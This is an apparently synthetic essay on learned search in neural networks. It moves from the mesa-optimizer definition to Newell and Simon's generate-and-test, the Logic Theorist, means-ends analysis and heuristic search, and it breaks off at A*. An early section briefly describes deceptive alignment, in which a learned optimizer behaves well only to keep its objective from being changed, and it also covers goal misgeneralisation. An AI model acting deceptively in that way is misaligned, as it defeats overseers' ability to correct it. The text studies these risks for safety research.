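# Generate-and-test, heuristic search and the definition of learned search in neural networks

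## What it means to say that a neural network searches

Search, in artificial intelligence, means solving a problem by producing possible answers and choosing among them. A chess program that works through thousands of moves before it plays one is searching, and so is a route planner that compares roads. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, built a theory of problem solving around this idea, and in the programs they had in mind, a programmer wrote the search procedure line by line. Nobody writes the procedure that a trained neural network carries out, so if a network searches, training must have produced the search. NicholasKees and janus (2022) call this learned search in *Searching for Search*, and they admit that they do not fully understand what they are asking when they ask whether a real system is searching.

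A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer holds many small units called neurons, and each neuron holds a number, its activation. To compute the activation *aᵢ* of a neuron, the computer multiplies every activation *aⱼ* in the previous layer by a number *wᵢⱼ* attached to the connection, adds up the products, adds a constant *bᵢ* and puts the total through a simple fixed function *σ*:

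*aᵢ* = *σ*(Σⱼ *wᵢⱼaⱼ* + *bᵢ*)

The numbers on the connections are called weights. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a toy network that labels pictures of animals. Its "paw" neuron feeds into "dog" with a weight of 18 and into "human" with a weight of 0.2, and the network outputs the label with the highest total. Neurons in real networks rarely represent anything so clear-cut. A forward pass is one run of the whole calculation, from input to output. A language model needs a forward pass for every word or piece of a word it writes.

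The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The computer runs the network on examples with known answers and measures the error, for instance as the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the right ones. It then works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the error fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

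new weights = old weights − *η* × gradient

Here *η* is a small number called the learning rate. Applying this rule many times is called gradient descent. The rule contains no term for how the network arrives at its answers, so any internal procedure that lowers the error is acceptable, whether or not it searches.

### The 2019 definition

Most discussions of learned search start from the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for "those elements that score high according to some objective function", and if that function is "explicitly represented within the system". The search space may consist of outputs, plans, strategies or policies, where a policy is a rule that gives an action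 for each situation.

The definition depends only on what happens inside a system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no procedure. The person who chose its design over others did the optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of ordinary image classifiers, which were optimized for low error by training but generally do not optimize anything themselves. Planning programs are optimizers, and so is gradient descent, because it searches possible weight settings for good ones.

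One optimizer can produce another. The outer one, usually gradient descent, is the base optimizer, and the error or reward it optimizes is the base objective. If the algorithm it finds is itself an optimizer, that algorithm is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", below instead of above). The criterion it uses to choose among its own candidates is the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to give good results in training. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the network running a certain kind of algorithm, not to a small agent inside it. The usual analogy is evolution, which selected humans for leaving offspring. Humans, however, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts it, act on objectives of their own such as pleasure, love and curiosity.

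Learned search matters to safety researchers because training checks a network's outputs, not the criterion the network uses to choose them. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red may learn the mesa-objective of reaching red things. An agent with that objective will navigate skilfully to the wrong place once the doors are blue. A mesa-optimizer that understood its own training might also behave well only for as long as it needed to keep its objective from being changed, a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment.

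A mesa-objective is easy to confuse with what the 2019 paper calls the behavioral objective, the goal an observer would infer from watching a system. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective, even a brick. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. It plainly behaved as if it was trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that inside it was mostly a collection of heuristics, rules of thumb that can be wrong, with not much search and no very coherent objective.

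### The template in symbols

What, then, would have to be going on inside? The usual picture has a generator *G*, which takes a problem *x* and produces candidates, an evaluation function *V*, which gives each candidate a score, and a selection rule, which uses the scores to choose:

*G*(*x*) → *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *cₙ*

*vᵢ* = *V*(*cᵢ*, *x*) for each candidate

output = the *cᵢ* with the highest *vᵢ*

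We call this the generate-and-evaluate template. Suppose *x* is a maze and *G* produces three routes of 14, 9 and 11 steps. If *V* is minus the number of steps, the scores are −14, −9 and −11, and the rule returns the second route.

In many procedures the scores also go back to the generator, so that the next candidate depends on how the earlier ones did:

*cₖ*₊₁ = *G*(*x*, *c*₁, *v*₁, …, *cₖ*, *vₖ*)

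In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) writes that a typical optimization algorithm constructs an element of the search space, gets feedback on how good it is, tries again, and eventually outputs a single choice. Textbooks on game-playing use the same parts. *Learning to Play* (2026) starts from the belief that most human chess players look a few moves ahead, judge the resulting positions and play the move they like best. It turns this process into a search function and a heuristic evaluation function.

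Generate-and-test is sometimes visible in a model's written output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prints a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned, together with the working of a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps. The model lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checks them against the clues and settles on coffee beans. It writes those candidates out over many forward passes. The harder question is whether anything similar happens within one forward pass, where there are only activations to examine. As NicholasKees and janus point out, information in a transformer (the design behind most current language models) moves only upward through the layers during a forward pass, which limits the number of sequential steps. A single pass therefore cannot examine a long list of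 candidates one after another. If the search needs a subroutine several times, the network must also learn it several times, in different layers.

### Two maze solvers

Suppose two programs solve mazes. The comparer lists the routes through a maze, measures each and returns the shortest. The lookup program has a table with one finished route for every maze it has been given, and returns the route listed there. Both programs give the same answers for the mazes in the table, so those answers can't be used to tell them apart, but only the comparer fits the 2019 definition. Hubinger and colleagues state that a model which learns the right output for each input separately will never be a mesa-optimizer.

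Training could plausibly produce either stored rules or search. A list of every turn in a large, complicated maze is long, while a general procedure for finding routes is short. A base optimizer that favors short descriptions might therefore arrive at the general procedure even if it only ever trained on one maze. Training on many mazes strengthens this effect, because a table covering all of them would be even longer. However, search uses computation every time it runs. A brute-force chess program may be much shorter than a book of openings, but looking up a move in the book takes less computation. The 2019 paper predicts that a penalty on running time would favor stored rules over mesa-optimizers. Reasoning alone can't settle which effect is stronger in a given network.

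An unfamiliar maze separates the comparer from the lookup program, which has no entry for it, but not from a program that always follows the wall on its right. That program will get from the entrance to the exit of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, and it never considers a second route. Its paths are often longer than necessary, so a careful observer would detect this particular rule, but a large enough collection of better rules would be much harder to detect. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the human example of a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who is probably not running a tree search. The grandmaster relies on heuristics that years of slower search helped to shape. Hubinger made the general point on AXRP that behavior in training cannot distinguish a model with an internal objective from a bundle of heuristics that produces the same results, even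 though the two may behave very differently in new situations.

So the evidence has to come from inside the network, where it is also easy to misread. Researchers often train a probe, a small separate model that reads information from the network's activations. If a probe can tell which word a language model will write several words from now, that does not by itself show that the model planned the word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could likely predict this model's future outputs, even though the task requires no planning. A definition of planning inside a model should therefore make claims about mechanism that researchers can test by changing an internal representation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The same standard is reasonable for search.

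### Four questions

Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that it would be hard to judge whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer, partly because networks were so hard to interpret and partly because no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed. It helps to take the template apart and ask about the pieces:

1. What are the candidates?
2. What produces them?
3. What scores them, and is the scorer separate from the generator?
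4. How do the scores decide what the procedure tries next or returns?

The comparer's candidates are routes. The lookup program has no candidates, because it never holds two routes for the same maze. But candidates need not be complete answers. NicholasKees and janus note that a chess player may search through threats instead of moves, because any good plan has to deal with the threats first. A researcher who looked only for representations of whole moves would miss this kind of search.

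Generators can be crude or well informed. If a generator lists every route, including those with loops, the evaluation function has to reject many of them. A generator that never doubles back excludes some of those routes before evaluation.

We can test whether a program has a separate scorer by trying to replace it. If we replace the comparer's evaluation function with one that rewards length, the rest of the program can stay the same and will return the longest route. NicholasKees and janus call this property retargetability and expect any general-purpose search to have it. The lookup program has no scorer to replace, so we would have to rewrite its table to get the longest routes.

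Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave Hubinger the example of a badly written maze program. Its variable "my_utility" is set to the length of the path, and its variable "my_maximizer" mistakenly contains a function that minimizes, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger replied that the program's real objective is the negative of the function labeled as utility. Similarly, a researcher who found the scorer in a neural network, but not the rule that acts on the scores, could get the network's objective backwards.

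Whether the animal-labeling network searches depends on how much separation one requires between generating candidates and scoring them. The network computes a number for each of three possible answers (dog, bear and human) and outputs the answer with the highest number. On a loose reading, this is generate-and-test, and every image classifier searches. However, no part of the network produces "dog" as a candidate for another part to examine. The list of labels is built into the wiring, and the sums that score "dog" also produce it as the answer, so there is no separate criterion that anyone could replace. This is a decent reason to exclude classifiers, as the 2019 paper does.

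## Generate-and-test: how Newell and Simon defined a problem

The idea of search as producing candidates and checking them goes back to work that Newell and Simon began with the programmer Cliff Shaw in 1955. Their first result was the Logic Theorist, a program that proves theorems in propositional logic, the logic of "not", "or" and "if". Some people regard it as the first artificial intelligence program. Its theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

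### The Logic Theorist

According to *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), Simon worked through the program by hand on 15 December 1955, before any computer ran it. In other hand simulations, his wife, children and graduate students played the parts of the machine. The program first produced a proof on a computer on 9 August 1956. A 1957 version proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. The program's proof of a later theorem, 2.85, was shorter than the published one, which delighted Russell.

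In *Executable Archaeology*, Moews and Shrager (2026) report running the original 1956 version on a computer, probably for the first time. It proved 40 of the 52 theorems, but only after a repair, because one routine in the published listing ran forever, replacing a variable with an expression that contained the same variable. The 1956 program also could not print a proof, only report whether it had found one.

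The program works backwards from the theorem it has to prove. First it checks whether the theorem is a special case of an axiom or of an earlier theorem. Theorem 2.01, the first that a computer proved, needs nothing more than this. In symbols, with ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and → for "implies", it is

(*p* → ¬*p*) → ¬*p*

One of the axioms is (*p* ∨ *p*) → *p*. Substituting ¬*p* for *p* gives (¬*p* ∨ ¬*p*) → ¬*p*. *Principia* defines *a* → *b* as ¬*a* ∨ *b*, so the part in brackets means *p* → ¬*p*, and the whole formula is the theorem, (*p* → ¬*p*) → ¬*p*.

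If no known result fits, the program looks for a different expression from which the theorem would follow, and tries to prove that instead. One of its methods, detachment, uses the rule that *b* follows from *a* and *a* → *b*. To prove *b*, the program finds a known result of the form *a* → *b* and makes *a* its new problem. Another method, chaining, uses the rule that *a* → *c* follows from *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*.

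Moews and Shrager print a run of a 1963 teaching version on theorem 2.55:

¬*p* → ((*p* ∨ *q*) → *q*)

The program already had the result (*A* ∨ *B*) → (¬*A* → *B*). With *p* for *A* and (*p* ∨ *q*) → *q* for *B*, the right-hand side of this result is the theorem. The left-hand side is then all that remains to prove:

*p* ∨ ((*p* ∨ *q*) → *q*)

This matched an earlier theorem, so the program stopped. It had produced three new problems and tried four times to match an expression to a known result, well below its limit of 50 for each. The candidates are expressions that would complete the proof if the program could prove them. Detachment and chaining generate them, and matching them against known results is the test.

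In their 1957 paper on the program, Newell, Shaw and Simon compared it with a much simpler procedure that they called the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys at typewriters would eventually reproduce all the books in the British Museum. The algorithm applies every permitted rule to the axioms in every possible way, does the same to the results, and continues until it produces the theorem. Given enough time, it will find a proof of any theorem that has one, but the number of expressions grows so fast that for most theorems the search would take too long to be practical.

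Unlike the British Museum algorithm, the Logic Theorist is not guaranteed to find a proof of every theorem. Its methods cannot prove theorem 2.13, *p* ∨ ¬¬¬*p*, however long it runs. But it chooses candidates better, because it uses the theorem to decide which expressions to produce. The British Museum algorithm produces the same expressions in the same order whatever the theorem is, and uses the theorem only to recognize when it has finished.

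Newell, Shaw and Simon also meant the Logic Theorist as an explanation of human thinking. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), they required a theory of problem solving to predict how well a solver performs and to explain which processes the solver uses and which mechanisms perform them. The program did only moderately well by that standard. People who thought aloud while working on logic problems were more goal-directed than the program, which led Newell, Shaw and Simon to develop a successor, the General Problem Solver.

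### A test and a generator

Newell and Simon received the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, in 1975. Their lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), contains the definition that concerns us here. To state a problem is to specify a test, which picks out the solutions, and a generator, which produces potential solutions. To solve the problem is to produce something with the generator that passes the test. Writing *T* for the test and *G* for the generator:

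*G* → *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, …

*T*(*cᵢ*) = yes or no

output = the first *cᵢ* for which *T*(*cᵢ*) = yes

Unlike the generate-and-evaluate template, this contains no scores, and the procedure never compares one candidate with another.

Newell and Simon used the definition to answer a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, and how they would recognize it if they found it. Someone who already knew what it was would have no need to look. Plato replied that learning is remembering what the soul knew in an earlier existence.

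The simpler reply is that a person can have the test without having the solution. Someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can still tell whether the safe is open. The test lets a person look for something in particular and recognize it, while the generator supplies things to try. In Newell and Simon's terms, we have a problem when we know what we want and our generator does not immediately produce it. In chess, checkmate is easy to recognize, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves.

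This works as long as a test exists. Meno and Socrates were trying to find out what virtue is, and it isn't clear what test an answer would have to pass. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, had already discussed a more ordinary case, an architect designing a house. The architect starts with no definite criterion for a finished design and no complete list of the materials and structures to consider. Simon thought that the architect supplies these along the way and that familiar methods then apply to the parts of the problem. Even so, the 1976 definition describes a problem that somebody has already formulated. Newell and Simon acknowledged that it was still an open research question how a system finds a suitable representation for a new problem.

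In the lecture, Newell and Simon also made a broader claim, the heuristic search hypothesis, about what they called physical symbol systems. These are machines that store patterns, such as formulas or chess positions, and can create, change and delete them. According to the hypothesis, such a system solves problems by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure". This means that it builds later candidates out of earlier ones, which the definition of a problem doesn't require, since a generator could satisfy the definition by producing unrelated guesses.

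Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical generalization, like the statement in biology that all living things consist of cells. Their evidence was twenty years of programs. A few worked at an expert level, such as Arthur Samuel's checkers player and DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules. Programs for chess and for some kinds of theorem proving had reached the level of competent amateurs. These programs are good evidence that search can solve such problems, but much weaker evidence that solving a problem always involves search, because researchers had designed many of them to search.

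### A lock and an equation

Take a lock with three dials, each showing the digits 0 to 9. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, and one of them opens the lock. The generator is any procedure that lists combinations, and the test is a pull on the handle. If every combination is equally likely to be the right one and the generator never repeats itself, the average number of trials is

(1 + 2 + … + 1,000) / 1,000 = 500.5

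A generator that picks combinations at random and keeps no record of which ones it has tried needs 1,000 trials on average. With a fourth dial, the lock has 10,000 combinations, and the average for a generator that never repeats a combination rises to 5,000.5. *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* (Bennett and Dietterich, 1986) treats the safe as the model case of generate-and-test, because a well-designed safe leaves no better method than trying combinations until one works.

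An equation allows a choice of methods. Newell and Simon discussed the general form *AX* + *B* = *CX* + *D*, and we can put in numbers:

5*X* + 3 = 2*X* + 12

One way to solve this is to guess. The generator counts upwards from 0, and the test puts each number into the equation and checks whether the two sides agree:

| *X* | Left side | Right side | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 | no |
| 1 | 8 | 14 | no |
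| 2 | 13 | 16 | no |
| 3 | 18 | 18 | yes |

The guesser finds the answer on its fourth trial partly by luck. If the 12 were a 13, the solution would be 10/3, and a generator of whole numbers would count forever without reaching it. The guesser also ignores useful information about how close each guess is. The gap between the two sides shrinks from 9 to 6 to 3 to 0, but the result of a yes-or-no test is the same "no" for each of the first three guesses.

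The other way is to change the equation itself, using only operations that leave its solution the same:

1. The equation is 5*X* + 3 = 2*X* + 12. The right side contains an unwanted 2*X*, so subtract 2*X* from both sides: 3*X* + 3 = 12.
2. The left side contains an unwanted 3, so subtract 3 from both sides: 3*X* = 9.
3. The *X* still has a 3 in front of it, so divide both sides by 3: *X* = 3.

Here the generator produces equations instead of numbers, and it gets each one by modifying the last. It is guided by two kinds of information. The first is that the solution stays the same when you add the same quantity to both sides, subtract it from both sides, or multiply or divide both sides by the same nonzero quantity. This is true for every equation of this type. The second is the difference between the current equation and the form "*X* = some number", which changes at every step. Choosing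 an action because it reduces such a difference is called means-ends analysis, and it was the central method of the General Problem Solver.

Newell and Simon admitted that this is an unusual example of search, "for though there were a few trials, there was no error". The solver never rejects an equation or has to choose between two. They still counted it as search because it generates a series of structures until one passes the test. It would hardly qualify under the narrower view of search as scoring several candidates and picking one. Similarly, a trained network that transformed its input step by step into an answer, without ever considering an alternative, could count as searching under Newell and Simon's account, but probably not under the 2019 definition, which requires a search for high-scoring elements.

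### What intelligent search needs

Intelligence doesn't help someone open the lock if nothing about the combinations indicates which one is right, because every method of choosing among the untried ones is equally good. Newell and Simon gave three conditions for intelligence to help: the space of candidates must contain some pattern, the solver must be able to detect it, and the generator must be able to behave differently depending on what the solver detects.

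Suppose the lock is badly made, so that each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit. The space of combinations now has a pattern, because a combination with one correct digit is detectably different from one with none. A safecracker who can hear the clicks can find the digits one dial at a time. Each dial takes 5.5 trials on average, so three dials take 16.5, compared with 500.5 for the perfect lock. The clicks don't help a safecracker who can't hear them. They also don't help a machine that records every click but still tries the combinations in order from 000 to 999, because its generator doesn't use that information.

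The equation solver meets all three conditions. Equations of this type have a regular structure, the solver can detect an unwanted term, and it then subtracts that term. The guesser fails the third condition, and its generator could not use the test's result anyway unless the test returned the size of the gap.

### Why one step at a time

Newell and Simon described search as serial, meaning that the system considers one candidate after another. They argued that a real machine or brain can carry out only so many operations in a given time, and that in any nontrivial problem the candidates far outnumber those operations. If a system does only a little work in each short interval, we may as well describe it as doing one thing at a time. Deciding how to divide its limited capacity then means deciding what it should do next.

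This also applies to parallel hardware. Suppose ten people work on ten identical copies of the three-dial lock and divide the combinations among themselves. They need 50.5 rounds on average instead of 500.5. With a fourth dial, the average is back to 500.5 rounds. Having ten times as many people offsets only one added dial, and the group still has to decide which combinations to try first. Newell and Simon explicitly excluded an imaginary machine that could add processors as fast as the number of candidates grew.

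The approximation is much worse when there are few candidates. Newell and Simon thought that parallel processing in the eye and ear gave people some of their advantage in seeing and hearing. A neural network computes all the activations in a layer in parallel, so a large enough layer could in principle check a thousand values of *X* at once. Someone who looked only for candidates appearing one after another would miss this kind of search.

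### How much search is a sign of intelligence?

It might seem to follow that a more intelligent system searches more. Newell and Simon argued that the amount of search is not a measure of intelligence at all. If each candidate leads to *B* new ones and the process continues for *D* steps, the number of candidates at the last step is

*B* × *B* × … × *B* = *Bᴰ*

A player who considers 30 moves in every position and looks four moves ahead has 30⁴ = 810,000 lines of play to examine. A player who considers only three moves in each position has 3⁴ = 81. Newell and Simon reported roughly the same ratio for chess, where programs sometimes examined a million branches or more and grandmasters seldom examined over a hundred. The grandmasters saved effort mainly by considering far fewer moves in each position, usually including the good ones, rather than by looking less far ahead. For the equation solver,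 *B* is 1, so it produces a single line of equations however many steps it needs.

Their other example is a checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. Can 31 tiles, each the size of two neighboring squares, cover the remaining 62 squares? A very patient solver could try every arrangement and find that none works. A better solver notices that the missing corners have the same color. This leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, but every tile covers one of each, so no arrangement can succeed. Newell and Simon conceded that this may not avoid search entirely, since the solver still has to find a helpful way of looking at the board.

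On this view, something is a problem because of the amount of search it would take without the relevant knowledge. A solver with that knowledge goes more or less straight to the answer, and searches where its knowledge is incomplete. The lecture also discusses how chess masters replace some of their search with recognition of familiar positions. Newell and Simon took the argument too far when they judged brute-force search an unpromising route to good chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with the help of extremely fast search. But the match supports their distinction between knowledge and search as much as it undermines their forecast, because Deep Blue examined vastly more positions than Kasparov and played only slightly better.

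### Weak methods

In a 1969 paper on ill-structured problems, Newell made generate-and-test part of a larger theory. According to Bennett and Dietterich, he hoped to treat every problem-solving method in artificial intelligence as an improvement on generate-and-test. He wanted to understand how a method's generality (the range of problems it applies to) is related to its power (how efficiently it solves them). He called methods that are very general but have little power "weak methods". They include generate-and-test, hill climbing (repeatedly moving to a better neighboring candidate) and heuristic search.

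The two equation solvers illustrate the trade-off between generality and efficiency. To make the guesser solve *X*² = 49, we only have to replace its test. The same generator counts up from 0 and stops at 7. The solver that transforms equations is far more efficient on the problems it was made for, but adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing will not turn *X*² = 49 into *X* = 7, so it would need a new operation.

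Weak methods are used when nobody knows enough about a problem to do better. Simon reports that Newell defined ill-structured problems as those for which only weak methods are available. Newell and Simon contrasted these with linear programming problems, where the task is to maximize a quantity such as profit under limits that are all simple sums. The calculation may be long, but mathematicians understand the structure of linear programming well enough that every step leads toward the solution. Scheduling and theorem proving had no comparable theory, so programs had to explore alternatives. Earl Sacerdoti, in *Automatic Problem Solving*, judged weak methods insufficient in practice for problems of any significant complexity.

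### One solution or the best one

A yes-or-no test is enough for what Bennett and Dietterich call find-one problems, in which any candidate that passes will do. The lock, the equation and the proof are all find-one problems. The Logic Theorist could stop at its first proof. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's, although its test did not require a shorter proof.

In a find-best problem, the solver must return the highest-scoring candidate, so a yes-or-no test of one candidate is no longer enough. For example, we can check that a nine-step route through a maze reaches the exit, but we can't tell whether it is the shortest without considering all the other routes. Bennett and Dietterich could keep the simple form, with one generator and one test, only by having the generator supply a proposed set of all solutions along with each candidate. The test then has to confirm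 that everything in the set is a solution, that the set is complete and that the candidate is its best member. Without the set, the test would have to generate all the other routes itself, and the generator would have no purpose.

We can avoid this by asking for a route of fewer than ten steps, which turns the task back into a find-one problem, but then we have to know what number to ask for. The usual solution is to give each candidate a graded score. Newell and Simon already discuss such scores for chess, where they replace a test that would take too much computation. A program can't follow every line of play to checkmate, so it estimates how promising each position is and chooses the move with the best estimate. Simon warned that this move can still be far from the one that would win the game.

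## Search through partial solutions: problem spaces, best-first search and beam search

A safecracker who tries whole combinations learns little from each failure. If 000 doesn't open the three-dial lock, 999 combinations remain. On the badly made lock, each dial clicks at the right digit, so if the first dial doesn't click at 0, the safecracker can rule out all 100 combinations that begin with 0. Listening for clicks lets the safecracker build the combination one digit at a time and reject a wrong partial combination without trying any of the ways to complete it.

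Most search programs work on unfinished answers like this, and people often do too. Newell and Simon published their mature theory of the process in a book, *Human Problem Solving* (1972). An article with the same title, by Simon and Newell (1971), summarizes it. One of their examples is a sum in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

Nine letters are left, and there are 9! = 362,880 ways to assign nine digits to them. Simon and Newell estimated that someone who made and tested five complete assignments a minute would need a month. Many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less, because they fill in a few letters at a time:

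1. In the rightmost column, 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over.
2. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O again. Since 0 is taken, E must be 9, with a 1 carried in.
3. In the leftmost column, 5 + G + 1 = R, so R is at least 7. In the second column from the right, L + L + 1 ends in R, so R is odd. Since 9 is taken, R is 7 and G is 1.
4. In the third column from the right, A + A plus any carry ends in 9. This requires a carry of 1 and makes A 4. The carry means that L + L + 1 is 17, so L is 8.
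5. The digits 2, 3 and 6 are left for O, B and N. N + 7 has to end in B and carry 1, so N is 6, B is 3 and O is 2.

The people Simon and Newell studied filled in the letters in roughly the same order. Together, the first four steps reduce 362,880 possibilities to six, though none of them produces a complete answer.

### States, operators and branching

In Newell and Simon's theory, a solver works in a problem space. A state is one situation in that space, such as "D is 5, T is 0, and 1 carries into the next column". An operator is an action that turns one state into another, such as assigning a digit to a letter. The search starts from an initial state and ends when it reaches a state that passes the goal test.

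VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, illustrates these parts with a puzzle about three men who must cross a river. Large weighs 200 pounds, Medium 120 and Small 80, and their boat holds at most 200 pounds. A state specifies which bank each man and the boat are on, so there are at most 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. The operator is a crossing with one of four permitted loads: Large, Medium, Small, or Medium and Small together. In the initial state everything is on the near bank, and in the goal state all three men are on the far bank.

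Not everyone who hears the puzzle constructs this problem space. One man of 60 immediately answered that it would take two trips, since there were 400 pounds of men and the boat could carry 200. When VanLehn asked how the boat got back, he suggested a system of ropes. Simon and Newell distinguish the task environment, an observer's description of the problem, from the problem space, the solver's own description. Researchers who study a neural network face the same difficulty, because the states that seem natural to them may not be the ones the network represents.

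We can draw the possible courses of a search as a tree, with the initial state at the top and a branch for every operator that applies. If *B* operators apply in each state, the tree has *Bᴰ* leaves after *D* steps. For real problems this count is only approximate, since the number of applicable operators varies from state to state. In the river puzzle, at most four operators apply in any state, so there are at most 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of five crossings. Those sequences pass through no more than 16 different states, so a program that recognizes states it has already reached can skip most of the sequences.

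The tree also shows why it helps to judge unfinished answers. Rejecting a state after *k* steps removes all the leaves below it, of which there are

*Bᴰ*⁻*ᵏ*

A search tree with ten branches per state and six steps has a million leaves. Rejecting a state after the first step removes 100,000 of them, while rejecting one after the fifth step removes ten. Early rejections save the most work, but the solver has the least information when it makes them, and a mistake can eliminate the best answer.

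At any point, a solver must choose which state to continue from and which operator to apply there. Simon and Newell found that people make judgments about both. Someone proving a theorem might abandon an expression because it was too complicated to work with (a judgment about a state) or remark that a certain rule looked applicable (a judgment about an operator). Simon and Newell explicitly allowed non-numerical evaluations like these.

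Since the theory left open where problem spaces come from, some people argued that the real problem solving is over once the solver has chosen one. Simon and Newell rejected this because people who work through a series of puzzles of the same type do not find the later ones trivial, even though the problem space from the first is still available.

### Means-ends analysis

The General Problem Solver, from 1957, was built around the choice of operator. Means-ends analysis, in full, works roughly like this:

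1. Compare the current state with the goal. If there is no difference, stop.
2. Name a difference and choose an operator that reduces it. If no operator does, this line of attack has failed.
3. If the operator applies in the current state, apply it and go back to step 1.
4. If it doesn't apply, make the missing condition a subgoal and use the same method to achieve it.

VanLehn used this method to model how a nine-year-old girl, whom he calls Cathy, solved the river puzzle aloud in about two minutes. All three men start on the near bank and must reach the far one, so Medium and Small sail across. The remaining difference is that Large is still on the near bank. The operator that removes it is for Large to sail across, but this requires the boat to be on the near bank, and it is now on the far one. Cathy noticed this herself, saying "I can't do it because someone has to sail the boat back."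 Returning the boat becomes the subgoal, so Small sails back. Large then crosses, which leaves Small on the near bank and the boat on the far bank. Medium sails back to fetch Small, and the two cross together.

Two of the five crossings take a man in the wrong direction. A solver that accepted only moves that brought more men across would get stuck after the first crossing. Means-ends analysis avoids this because the return trip achieves a subgoal, even though it increases the distance from the main goal.

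The method does not need to score rival candidates. It works with one current state and one named difference, and a simple version needs only a table that pairs each type of difference with an operator. The equation solver worked this way, with subtraction as the operator for an unwanted term.

When several operators would reduce the difference, however, the problem solver needs a way to choose between them. VanLehn's model of Cathy chooses the crossing that leaves the most men on the far bank, and breaks ties by choosing the one that leaves the most weight there. Small therefore brings the boat back the first time, not Medium. Sacerdoti describes the General Problem Solver and STRIPS, a later planning program, as choosing the operator that would reduce the difference most. Such a program compares possible next actions only until it picks one, and doesn't keep several partial plans to compare.

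Because the method follows one line at a time, it needs another procedure for when that line fails. The General Problem Solver used a form of depth-first search, which follows a line as far as it can and then returns to an earlier choice. Goals with several parts are especially difficult. As Sacerdoti points out, there is usually no good reason to work on one part before another, and the wrong order can lead to a long search for something impossible in that order.

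Sacerdoti also describes an early version of the General Problem Solver that worked on logic problems in two stages. It first solved a simplified problem, ignoring the connectives (such as "and" and "or") and the order of the symbols. It then used the steps of that solution as a skeleton for the full proof. A skeleton is a partial solution too, but it extends from the start to the goal and lacks only the details.

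Means-ends analysis was the center of Newell and Simon's theory for about a decade. By 1971 they regarded it as a special case, because the difference between a state and the goal can also show how much progress the state represents. A solver can use this to choose which state to continue from.

### The Graph Traverser

Doran and Michie (1966), in *Experiments with the Graph Traverser program*, observed that some researchers concentrated on selecting operators and others on evaluating states. Their program, written at the University of Edinburgh, relied entirely on evaluating states. To apply it to a new problem, the user supplied two procedures. "Develop" took a state and listed every state one move away. "Evaluate" assigned a state a number meant to reflect its distance from the goal, with low numbers for promising states.

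The program repeatedly took the undeveloped state with the lowest value, developed it, and evaluated and stored any new states, each with a pointer to the state that had led to it. When the goal appeared, the program followed the pointers back to the start and printed the path. This is best-first search. The next state to develop can be anywhere in the tree, so when a promising line deteriorates, the program switches to one it left earlier.

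One test problem was the eight-puzzle, in which eight numbered pieces slide around a 3 × 3 frame with one empty square. Groups of people new to the puzzle achieved a path efficiency of 30 to 40 percent, meaning that the shortest solution had 30 to 40 percent as many moves as theirs. At that rate, they would take between 55 and 73 moves to solve a puzzle that can be solved in 22.

Doran and Michie's evaluation function combined a distance count with a penalty for pieces out of sequence. The distance count was the total number of moves the pieces would need to get home if no other piece were in the way. For example, the count is 2 if the 5 and the 6 are each one square from home and everything else is in place. The penalty applied to pieces that were not followed by the right neighbor going around the edge.

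Another program had already solved the eight-puzzle by brute force. It worked outwards from the goal through all 20,160 solvable positions with an empty center, which guaranteed the shortest path. Doran and Michie designed the Graph Traverser to favor a short search, which they called economical, over a short path, which they called elegant.

Because separate procedures generate and score states, one can see what the evaluation function contributes by changing it and keeping the generator the same. If "evaluate" returns the same number for every state, the program still works, but it only enumerates states systematically until it reaches the goal by chance. Doran and Michie call the function "worse than useless" if it tends to give low values to states that are far from the goal.

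### A*: adding the cost so far

The Graph Traverser's values ignored how many moves it had taken to reach a state, so the program could return a needlessly long path. Nils Nilsson first proposed using its method to plan routes for Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Bertram Raphael suggested adding the distance already covered. The resulting algorithm, A* (pronounced "A star"), appeared in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968). It gives each state *n* the value

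*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

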